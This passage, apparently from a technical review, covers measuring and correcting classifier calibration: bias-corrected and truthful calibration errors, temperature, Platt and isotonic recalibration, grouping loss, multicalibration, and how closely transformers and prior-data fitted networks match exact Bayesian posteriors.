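One remedy is to subtract the part of the error that chance is expected to produce. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a correction for ECE that treats the observed frequency in each bin as a normal variable with variance $\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)/n_m$, calculates how much this variation inflates the gap, and subtracts the result. The correction is simpler for squared gaps. Kumar and colleagues took that version from meteorology and proved that, when there are many bins, it needs far fewer cases than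 the uncorrected estimate.

For the 200 patients, the average squared gap is 0.0043, and we would expect 0.0050 from chance alone. The corrected estimate is therefore slightly below zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that this can happen with any finite sample. Most of the 0.0050 comes from the three middle bins, which hold only 50 patients between them.

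No estimator of calibration error is best in every situation. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared seven of them. One based on smoothing had the least bias when the simulated network was perfectly calibrated, but very high bias in realistic cases. The choice between the next two depended on how miscalibrated one expected the network to be. Other smoothed estimators choose the amount of smoothing automatically. Like them, the smooth calibration error from the previous section doesn't need bins.

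*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins by training a second model to predict, from the output alone, whether each output is too high or too low. It tests these predictions on cases not used in training. Each case's score is the label minus the output if the prediction is "too low", and the output minus the label if it is "too high". The average score equals the true calibration error if every prediction is right, and wrong predictions can only lower it. Chance in the labels no longer inflates the result, so on average the estimate is at or below the true error. On test problems with known errors, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two classes and the most accurate of five for more classes.

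An estimate of calibration error also needs an uncertainty range. Kumar and colleagues used the bootstrap, which recalculates the error on many random resamples of the test cases. This shows how much the estimate varies but doesn't remove its upward bias, so the range for a perfectly calibrated network can lie entirely above zero. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds a range around a bias-corrected estimate.

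To test whether a network is calibrated, one can replace the real labels with labels drawn at random according to the network's output probabilities, recalculate the ECE, and repeat this many times. The resulting ECEs show the range to expect from a calibrated network with the same outputs. For the 200 patients, they average about 0.038 with a standard deviation of about 0.013, so the measured 0.06 is suspicious but not conclusive.

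The calibration slope, one of the measures used in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026), gives a clearer answer here. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the labels on the log-odds of the network's output. A slope of 1 means that the outputs have the right spread, and a slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. For the 200 patients the slope is 0.68 with a standard error of 0.09, which a calibrated network would rarely produce by chance. The slope detects the problem more easily because it combines evidence from all the bins about one pattern of error, but it can miss other patterns, such as errors confined to outputs near 0.5.

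A small estimated calibration error doesn't guarantee that a network will pass a test for calibration. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops such a test, found no clear relation across several ImageNet networks between a network's bias-corrected error and whether it passed.

### Measures that cannot be gamed

Chance error can also make a less informative network look better calibrated. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and a network outputs each of them exactly. If only cases with identical outputs share a bin, every case is alone in its bin. The observed frequency in each bin is then 0 or 1, so every gap, and therefore the ECE, is at least 1/3. A network that outputs 0.5 for every case has a single bin, and its ECE is close to zero.

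*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on real tabular data. On one measure related to ECE, a classifier that ignored the inputs and always returned the class frequencies had the best average rank.

Hartline and colleagues call a measure truthful if, on average, no outputs score better than the true probabilities. To see how they achieve this, take a bin of cases with outputs $r_t$, labels $y_t$ and true probabilities $p_t$. The average squared sum of the errors is

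$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_t (r_t-y_t)\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(\sum_t (r_t-p_t)\Big)^2+\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)$$

The last term is due to chance. The squared version of ECE divides this term by the number of cases in the bin, so small bins count for more, and spreading the outputs over more bins raises the score. Without that division, the chance terms add up to the same total however the outputs group the cases, and true probabilities make the other term zero, so no other outputs can get a lower score on average.

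Their own measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, divides the outputs at a random threshold q, squares the sum of the errors on each side, and averages over all thresholds. With n cases it is

$$E_q\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

The user doesn't have to choose a number of bins, and sorting the outputs is the slowest part of the calculation.

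*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extended the idea to more than two classes. A top-label measure needs an extra term of at most 1/n, or a network could improve its score by changing which class it ranks first. Lu, Wu and colleagues tested image networks on CIFAR-100 at many stages of training, after temperature scaling. With the usual top-label error, the relation between calibration and accuracy reversed when the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000. With the truthful measures, more accurate networks had lower calibration errors whatever the number of bins.

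This stability arises because a calibrated network's expected score is its loss on individual cases divided by n, as Lu and colleagues show. For the classwise measure, that loss is the ordinary squared error, so ranking well-calibrated networks by squared error would give the same order. Lu and colleagues caution that their guarantees may not hold for badly calibrated networks, including many post-trained language models.

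### Comparing average outputs with class frequencies

The quickest check is to compare the network's average outputs with the class frequencies. Richard and Lippmann recommended this, crediting a 1990 paper by Wan, and suggested measuring the difference with relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the difference is large, the outputs can't be the posterior probabilities for that population.

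One calibration check compares the network's average output for each class with that class's frequency. A softmax network usually passes this check on its training data, because minimising cross-entropy makes the two equal. The check is more useful on held-out cases from the population of interest, where it can reveal the effects of class weights, resampling or a prior shift.

It also misses errors that cancel. In the example with 200 patients, 38% of the tumours are malignant and the average output is also 0.38, although the network is overconfident at both ends. With so few patients, chance could produce a difference of up to about 4 percentage points between the two figures.

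### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration leaves the network's weights alone and passes its outputs through a simple function fitted on held-out cases. Temperature scaling divides every class score by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

$$\hat y_j=\frac{e^{o_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{o_k/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 moves the outputs towards uniform, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. The order of the classes never changes, so the accuracy stays the same. The best T gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out cases.

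With two classes, this amounts to dividing the log-odds by T. If each of the 200 patients has exactly the average output of their bin, cross-entropy is lowest at T = 1.44, where it falls from 0.466 to 0.441. An output of 0.94 has log-odds of 2.75, which become 2.75/1.44 = 1.91, or a probability of 0.87. An output of 0.05 has log-odds of −2.94, which become −2.05, or a probability of 0.11.

Platt scaling fits a constant as well as a slope, so it can also move all the log-odds up or down. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher output never gets a lower corrected value. It starts with the observed frequency at each output and merges neighbouring outputs into groups wherever the frequencies are out of order, so the correction is a step function.

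| Original output | Observed frequency | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| **ECE on these patients** | | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0 |

The zero for isotonic regression is not evidence of good calibration, because the method copied the observed frequencies, including their chance errors. One of those frequencies comes from only ten patients, so the final measurement needs fresh cases.

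**Temperature scaling** needs the least data. Data from the 200 patients are enough to narrow T to between about 1.2 and 1.9. But because the method has only one parameter, it can't correct an error that differs between classes, or a shift in the log-odds like the one class weights produce. In this example, it raises the average output slightly, from 0.38 to 0.40, while Platt scaling keeps it at 0.38.

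**Platt scaling** needs only a little more data. A common mistake is to apply it to the probabilities instead of the log-odds. A logistic curve fitted to the probabilities can't leave them all unchanged, so this version distorts even a perfectly calibrated network's outputs.

**Isotonic regression** needs much more data because it fits a staircase, estimating a separate frequency for each step. Estimating a frequency near one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 cases, so 15 steps could take 1,500. With small samples it overfits. It can also disturb the ranking of cases by creating ties, as *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes. At the ends of the staircase it can return exactly 0 or 1, and then a single case with the opposite outcome makes the cross-entropy infinite.

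### Which correction to use

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, tested dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. It ranked the methods by how much each lowered the squared error on test cases. Recalibration can't add information about the class, so a fall in a proper loss such as squared error must come from better calibration. The paper avoided ranking by ECE because a constant output scores well on it, and because methods that sort outputs into bins scored well on ECE but increased the squared error.

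For two classes, Platt scaling on the log-odds and two closely related methods did best overall. Smooth corrections did better than stepwise ones. For example, a version of isotonic regression that joins the steps with straight lines did better than the standard version. Recalibration helped some networks more than others. On older types of model for tabular data, no method consistently did better than leaving the outputs uncorrected. On images, the uncorrected outputs did worse than more than 80% of the methods on average.

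With more classes, extra parameters helped only when penalties constrained them. Matrix scaling, which replaces T with a full matrix of weights and has K(K + 1) parameters for K classes, barely improved on temperature scaling. The best method overall had just as many parameters, but used penalties suited to the amount of data and the number of classes.

Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling lowered cross-entropy in only 49.8% of their trials, and that the strongest models seldom gained from any correction. Isotonic regression reduced the average squared error by 3.7% but slightly raised the average cross-entropy, probably because of outputs at or near 0 and 1. Some of the harm may have come from the recalibrated models having fewer training cases than the originals, rather than from the corrections themselves, because some cases were used to fit the correction.

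*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found that isotonic regression worked best for four of five models on a benchmark for predicting which customers will leave a telephone company. Temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles trained with class weights, whose outputs formed two peaks. Class weights shift the log-odds, and dividing by T can't undo that shift, so this result doesn't contradict *CalArena*. The result suggests checking the reliability diagram before choosing a method.

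Kumar and colleagues first fit a smooth curve, then replace its values in each bin with their average. The corrected network has a limited number of possible outputs, which makes its calibration error easier to measure. With 100 bins, this method's error on CIFAR-10 was 35% lower than that from using the observed frequency in each bin. *Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) learns a lower and an upper limit for the outputs, which suits a network whose most extreme outputs are the least reliable. A temperature of 1.44 only lowers an output of 0.9999 to 0.998, but a limit can lower it to 0.95 without changing moderate outputs much.

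### Training the corrector along with the network

Kalampalikis and colleagues train the corrector at the same time as the network and on the same cases, so they need no held-out cases for the correction. The corrector has the same cross-entropy loss as the network but a lower learning rate. In the simplest version, the corrector is the network's own final layer, so the only change to ordinary training is that this layer learns more slowly.

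The table gives the cross-entropy on test images for their 101-layer network. The shifted versions contain rotated house numbers and corrupted CIFAR images.

| Test images | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Slow final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.98 | 1.78 | 1.08 |
| House numbers, shifted | 5.29 | 3.05 | 2.43 |
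| CIFAR-10, shifted | 2.03 | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-100, shifted | 5.70 | 3.32 | 2.88 |

On unshifted images, the slow final layer matched or beat temperature scaling. Some of the large gain on CIFAR-100 came from accuracy rising from 65.0% to 70.5%, rather than from better calibration. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the slow final layer did worse than temperature scaling, and accuracy fell from 74.3% to 68.8%. With a vision transformer, the slow final layer and ordinary temperature scaling each lowered the cross-entropy from 0.81 to 0.76, while a temperature trained along with the network left it at 0.81.

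The reason this works is not obvious. If a network classifies every training case correctly, the temperature with the lowest training loss is close to zero, which would make overconfidence worse. The slow learning rate probably helps by limiting how much the final layer's weights grow before training stops. The weights may still be the wrong size, so a network trained this way needs the same test on held-out cases as any other.

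### Testing again on fresh cases

The final test should compare the cross-entropy or squared error before and after the correction, and repeat the reliability diagram and calibration slope. If the loss doesn't fall, the original outputs are preferable. When data are too scarce for a separate test set, cross-validation can replace it by fitting the correction on most of the held-out cases, testing it on the rest, and rotating until every case has been tested once.

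A correction can stop working when the inputs change. On the rotated house numbers, the temperature-scaled network had a cross-entropy of 3.05, which is worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10%.

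## Testing whether calibrated outputs are the true posterior

A network can pass every test in the previous section and still be far from the posterior, because errors in opposite directions can cancel among cases that share an output. Training may not remove these errors, since the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues about adjusting a network's outputs guarantees only calibration.

### Calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss

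Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure what the calibration tests miss with a split of the expected loss that Kull and Flach published in 2015. For one class, let S be the output, Q the true posterior, and Y the label, which is 1 if the case belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. Let C be the average of Q among all cases with output S. The error Y − S is then the sum of Y − Q, Q − C and C − S. Squaring this sum and averaging over the population gives

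$$E[(Y-S)^2]=E[(S-C)^2]+E[(C-Q)^2]+E[Q(1-Q)]$$

The cross terms are zero because Y − Q averages to zero at each x, and Q − C averages to zero among cases with the same output.

The calibration loss, $E[(S-C)^2]$, is the average squared gap between the output $S$ and the class frequency $C$ among cases with that output. The grouping loss, $E[(C-Q)^2]$, measures how much the true posterior $Q$ varies among those cases. The irreducible loss, $E[Q(1-Q)]$, remains even if every output is the posterior, because cases with the same $x$ can belong to different classes. The excess loss, which a better network could avoid, is the sum of the calibration and grouping losses. For squared error, it equals the average squared distance between the output and the posterior.

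In the earlier two-bit example, the posterior of class A is 0.8 when the bits agree and 0.2 when they differ. The best a first-order network can do is output 0.5 for every case. Half of all cases belong to class A, so the network's calibration loss is zero. But each output is 0.3 away from the posterior, so the grouping loss is 0.3², or 0.09.

| Network and loss | Calibration | Grouping | Irreducible | Total |
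|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, squared error | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| First-order, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Second-order, squared error | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The total loss and the calibration loss are easy to estimate from held-out cases, but the remainder is hard to divide. If the labels were fair coin tosses, a constant output of 0.5 would have the same total loss of 0.25 and the same reliability diagram, yet it would be exactly the posterior. Telling the two situations apart requires looking at the inputs.

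Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibration leaves the grouping loss unchanged if it never maps two different outputs to the same value. A step-function correction, such as isotonic regression, can increase the grouping loss by merging outputs whose class frequencies differ.

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that, under these definitions, the grouping loss is zero whenever each input has its own output. Adding a different tiny amount to the 0.5 for each of the four bit patterns would therefore turn the whole 0.09 into calibration loss. No practical reliability diagram would show this, because any bin around 0.5 would contain all four patterns. In practice, the definitions have to treat nearly equal outputs as the same.

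### Estimating the grouping loss

Perez-Lebel and colleagues built the first estimator of grouping loss that needs only one label per case. It looks for regions of the input space where cases with similar outputs have different class frequencies:

1. Split the held-out cases into two halves, and sort each half into bins by output. They used 15 bins.
2. Within each bin, use the first half to fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the input. The branches of the tree divide the cases into regions.
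3. In the second half, calculate the class frequency in each region and the variance of these frequencies around the frequency for the whole bin.
4. Subtract the variance that chance alone would produce.
5. Subtract the variance that arises because a bin contains slightly different outputs.

For step 4, suppose a bin has n cases and class frequency c, and region j has $n_j$ cases and frequency $\mu_j$. The amount to subtract is

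$$\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{\mu_j(1-\mu_j)}{n_j-1}-\frac{c(1-c)}{n-1}$$

For example, suppose a bin around 0.7 holds 100 cases in two regions of 50, with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8. The variance between regions is 0.0100, and the correction for chance is 0.0020. If the outputs are calibrated and spread evenly over a bin of width 1/15, the correction for binning is 0.0004. Subtracting both corrections leaves an estimate of about 0.0077, so the true posteriors in this bin typically differ from 0.7 by at least 0.09.

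In a simulation where the true grouping loss was known, the corrected estimate came close to it when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest aiming for about a dozen cases per region.

They then tested 27 image networks from 15 families, all trained on ImageNet, on three datasets: ordinary ImageNet photographs, photographs with artificial snow, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. These datasets have too few images per class to test each class separately, so the test uses only two classes, correct and incorrect predictions. The table gives the estimated grouping loss on each dataset.

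| Network | Ordinary photographs | Snow | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R, after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ViT L-16 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ResNet-152 | −0.001 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| AlexNet | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The corrections can push an estimate slightly below zero. For ConvNeXt Large on ImageNet-R, an estimate of 0.055 means that the true chance of a correct prediction typically differs by at least 0.23 from the average for its output. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration loss to zero to three decimal places but left the grouping loss almost unchanged. The regions seemed to reflect an image's realism and type of rendition. At the same output, predictions were right more often than average for sketches and less often for tattoos.

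BART, a language model, judged whether a question was about a given topic. Its estimated grouping loss was 0.000 on the five topics used in training. On five new topics it was 0.015, both before and after recalibration. Distribution shift therefore increased the measurable grouping loss for both images and text.

### Why the estimate is only a lower bound

The estimator misses any variation within a region. In the two-bit example, dividing the cases by the first bit gives two regions that each have a class frequency of 0.5, so the estimate is zero. Dividing them by both bits recovers the full 0.09. In the 30-bit version, where the class depends on whether the number of ones is even, the estimate is zero for any division that ignores at least one bit.

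The near-zero results for ordinary photographs are therefore weak evidence that the outputs are the true posterior. Suppose a network gives 0.7 to its predicted class for a set of clear photographs and is right for 70% of them. A person could usually name the object in each photograph, so the true posterior given the pixels is close to 0 or 1. The grouping loss in this set is then close to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The estimator can miss most of this loss because the tree divides the images using the network's own last hidden layer, which may lack the information that separates right predictions from wrong ones. A large estimate would still show that the outputs are not the true posterior.

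*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) compares error rates between subgroups of language model answers that have the same confidence. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) finds that label smoothing calibrated a network's confidence but increased its grouping loss, which made correct and mistaken predictions harder to tell apart.

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) worked out how much grouping loss harms decisions based on the outputs. In the earlier group with a calibrated cancer risk of 0.6, half the people certainly have cancer and the other half have a 20% risk. If a false alarm and a missed cancer each count as one unit of harm, the best rule is to treat anyone whose risk exceeds 0.5, so everyone with an output of 0.6 is treated. In the low-risk half, treatment causes an average of 0.8 units of harm per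 person, while no treatment causes 0.2. Averaged over the whole group, the avoidable harm is 0.3 units per person. Their formula gives a lower bound of 0.24 on this avoidable harm, using only the output, the grouping loss of 0.16 and the threshold.

If a missed cancer carries a loss of nine units, the threshold falls to 0.1. Treating everyone is then right for both halves, so the same grouping loss does no harm. Grouping loss matters for a decision only when the true posteriors behind an output fall on both sides of the threshold. Outputs that are not true posteriors may therefore be good enough for someone with a single fixed decision to make.

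### Looking for a better model

A simpler test is to train a second model on the same inputs and compare the two models' losses on held-out cases. No model has a lower expected squared error than the posterior, so if the second model's expected loss is lower than the first's, the first model's loss exceeds the posterior's by at least that difference. In the two-bit example, a second-order network lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, and this difference of 0.09 is the entire grouping loss. With 100 test cases, the standard error of the difference is about 0.024, so 100 cases are enough to detect it.

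Recalibrating both models before comparing them removes most of the difference due to calibration, so the remaining difference mainly reflects grouping loss. Giving the second model the first model's output as an additional input can also help, because the second model then only has to learn what the first one missed.

Both models must receive the same description of each case. If the second model also receives a blood test result, a lower loss shows that the blood test is informative, but the first model's outputs could still be the posterior given its own inputs. If several good models fail to lower the loss, that is some evidence that the outputs are the posterior, but not proof, since the models may all miss the same pattern.

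### Calibration within many subgroups

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and co-workers introduced in 2018 as a standard of fairness, requires a network to be calibrated within each of many overlapping subgroups. One version of the test multiplies each error, Y − S, by a function of the input and output, such as one that equals 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else. The average product must be close to zero for every function in a chosen collection.

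For the first-order network in the two-bit example, the group of cases whose bits agree gives an average of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the network clearly fails the test on that group. The groups defined by either bit alone give zero. The test therefore detects an error only if its list includes a group over which the error doesn't average to zero. Passing for every possible group would mean that the outputs were the posterior, but no finite dataset could support such a test.

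When a group fails the test, the output for that group can be corrected. Raising the output by 0.3 where the bits agree lowers the squared error over the whole population by 0.045, and lowering it by 0.3 where they differ removes another 0.045. Multicalibration algorithms repeat such corrections until no group on the list fails.

By the earlier theorem of Błasiok and colleagues, large networks with the lowest expected loss need no such repairs for groups that a smaller network could pick out. The theorem excludes some exceptional network sizes, which a small penalty on the number of nodes avoids. These results hold even if the network's outputs are not close to the posterior. The theorem therefore gives some reason to trust a large, well-trained network's average output within such groups, but not its output for an individual case.

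Chance affects this test more than an ordinary calibration test because it takes the worst result among many groups. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to simulated data with 53 groups and ten output bins, and even the true probabilities received a positive error at every sample size. As with expected calibration error, a positive result does not by itself mean that the outputs have failed the test.

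### Several labels for the same input

If the same input has two independent labels, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the distance from the posterior is no longer hidden. At a fixed x, each label averages Q, and the two errors are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages:

$$E[(Y_1-S)(Y_2-S)]=E[(Q-S)^2]$$

The right side is the full excess loss, not just a lower bound on it. In the two-bit example, two labels for the same input agree 68% of the time. With S = 0.5, the product is 0.25 when they agree and −0.25 when they differ, so it averages 0.09. A thousand pairs would measure this average with a standard error of about 0.007. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), which proposes training models to predict pairs of labels, notes that grouping loss is hard to bound from above without paired data.

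With binary inputs, a dataset may already contain many labels for the same input x. At the clinic with a single yes-or-no finding, all patients with ragged tumours share the same x, so the 77% malignancy rate among them estimates the posterior directly. With thirty yes-or-no findings, few patients share a pattern, and with continuous measurements almost none do.

For photographs and text, researchers instead ask many people to label the same item. Dai and colleagues list three such collections: CIFAR-10H and Fashion-MNIST-H for images, and ChaosNLI for whether one sentence follows from another. These labels measure how often people choose each class, which can depend on the instructions they receive. Those frequencies are the right target if human judgement defines the class, but not for a tumour, because the proportion of pathologists who call a slide malignant isn't the proportion of patients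 with such slides who have cancer.

A few labels per input also aren't enough to determine each posterior. If Q is 0.8, the observed fraction among ten labels has a standard deviation of 0.13. In simulations, Dai and colleagues found that a model could predict the distribution of observed fractions well and still be far from the distribution of true probabilities. The gap narrowed with more labels per input.

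### Simulated data with a known posterior

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distribution and so can calculate every posterior. Richard and Lippmann took this approach in their 1991 experiments, and Manokhin and Grønhaug list several standard problems that allow it. In one of them, Breiman's "ringnorm", the classes have different variances, and a HOPP on continuous inputs can fail completely when they do.

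Dai and colleagues extended the method to text. They wrote programs that generate short memos about paper submissions, company debts and possible leaks by an AI system. Each memo has a yes-or-no outcome and reveals only some of the facts that determine it. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden facts consistent with the memo gives the exact posterior.

In the leak problem, an AI system holds a secret letter and may write it at a certain position in a file name. It does so half the time, and otherwise the letter there is random. The auditor knows only that the secret is one of, say, eight letters. If the system leaked the secret, the letter at that position is always one of the eight. If not, the chance that it is one of the eight is 8/26. When the letter is one of the eight, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + 8/26), or 0.765, that the system leaked the secret. The memo doesn't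 mention the position, so a model has to work it out from examples.

Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 labelled memos for each problem and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their probabilities from the true ones. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest for submissions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the other two problems. More examples did not always help. On submissions, Jev's divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.203 as the number of examples increased from 0 to 50, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. When the true probability is 0.5, a model that outputs 0.79 has a divergence of about 0.2, and one that outputs 0.87 has about 0.4.

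A simulation tests a network design and training method on one kind of problem, so its result may not carry over to real data. The simulation is more relevant if it uses real inputs with new labels drawn from a fitted model, as Bai and colleagues did with photographs.

### Transformers compared with exact Bayesian answers

The most precise recent tests use transformers, the design behind most language models. The input x is a sequence of symbols, and the classes are the possible next symbols. Each sequence follows a rule whose details are drawn anew for that sequence, so the network can't memorise the answers and has to infer the details from the earlier symbols.

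Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such tests "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one, each sequence uses a random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols. The network sees some pairs and must predict the partner of a new symbol. After 16 pairs, four partners remain possible, so the posterior probability of each is 0.25. The entropy of a 2.67-million-weight transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. A plain feedforward network of the same size, which received the whole sequence at once, was off by 1.85 bits.

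In another test, a hidden state changes at random and produces the visible symbols. The transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits over 50 steps. Equal entropies don't guarantee equal probabilities, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the divergence from the exact answer. The divergence was 0.0008 for new symbols in the mapping task and 0.0001 in the hidden-state task.

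This accuracy depended on the details of the set-up. In a comparison of designs on the hidden-state task, another transformer of nearly the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the sequence, had an error of 0.024 bits, and the LSTM, an older recurrent network, had an error of 0.41 bits.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) showed that input coding can determine whether training reaches the posterior. Half of the sequences used an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of 16 symbols, and the other half used a rotation, which adds the same number to every symbol and wraps around at 16. After three pairs that fit a rotation, the posterior probability of a rotation is 0.995.

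| How the symbols represent numbers | Average entropy error (bits) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary numbers | 0.12 |
| Arbitrary labels, the same in every sequence | 0.009 |
| Arbitrary labels, reshuffled for each sequence, with a key at the start | 1.28 |

The key makes all three codes equally informative, so they have the same posterior and the same lowest possible loss. Yet with reshuffled labels, even a network with 316 million weights had an error of 1.17 bits. A separate network learned to read the key perfectly, but one that had to read it and then do the addition was right only 18.6% of the time, so training failed to combine the two steps. When the rule didn't involve arithmetic, for example when the mapping always swapped symbols in pairs, the error with reshuffled labels was only 0.009 bits. So a code can greatly affect the error even when it loses no information, and for reasons unrelated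 to whether its inputs are binary.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, found that some structure takes a larger network to learn. In their hardest coding test, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently, and the table linking symbols to pairs was hidden and different in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss compared with a predictor given full information about the sequence was 0.038 bits for the exact Bayesian answer, 0.040 for eight-layer transformers, and 0.134 to 0.143 for two-layer transformers trained on less data. Bayesian prediction that ignored the pairs lost 0.124 bits, so the small transformers had learned nothing useful from the hidden structure.

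They also tested what happens when the assumptions are wrong. After training transformers with a fixed table for 64 symbols, they scrambled the table without giving the networks any indication of the change. The transformers' loss was then 2.309 bits per symbol, compared with 2.299 for exact Bayesian prediction based on the old table. The close match confirms that the transformers had learned the Bayesian calculation for their training data, but their predictions still got worse when the data changed.

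### Networks trained to approximate Bayesian prediction

These experiments resemble a practical method, the prior-data fitted network. The best-known example is TabPFN, a classifier for tables of data. Instead of training on one dataset and then receiving one new case at a time, as an ordinary classifier does, a prior-data fitted network trains on a very large number of simulated datasets. It can then take a whole labelled dataset together with a new case and return class probabilities without further training.

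The target of its outputs is different too. The network's input is the labelled dataset D plus the new case x, so cross-entropy leads it towards P(class | x, D) under the simulator. Agarwal and colleagues give the proof, which is the same as for an ordinary classifier. If θ stands for the unknown details of a simulated task, this probability is

$$P(\text{class}\mid x,D)=\int P(\text{class}\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

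This is an average over the possible tasks, each weighted by how well it explains D. A Bayesian neural network similarly averages over possible values of its weights, but here the network's weights are fixed. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses the term "Bayes gap" for how far such a network falls short of the exact average.

A network with no Bayes gap may still not match the posterior in the real population. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins whose chance of a 1 was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins whose chance could be anything from 0 to 1. After ten 1s in a row, the Bayesian probability of another 1 is 0.80 under the first assumption and 0.92 under the second. Both answers are correct under their own assumptions, but only the first matches a coin whose real chance is 0.8. On such coins, the first transformer saved 2.293 bits over 256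 predictions compared with the second, almost exactly the theoretical saving of 2.290 bits from using the right prior.

A prior-data fitted network thus depends on how closely its simulated data resemble the user's data, especially when D is small. It also depends on the range of simulated tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models transformers as weighted mixtures of a predictor that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises beyond them. This mixture model explained about 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on linear regression. A network closer to the memorising predictor may treat a new dataset as if it came from one of its training tasks.

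TabPFN's outputs can therefore be called approximately Bayesian with more justification than an ordinary classifier's, but only relative to TabPFN's simulator. Checking whether its outputs match P(class | x) among real patients still requires the same held-out tests as for any other network.
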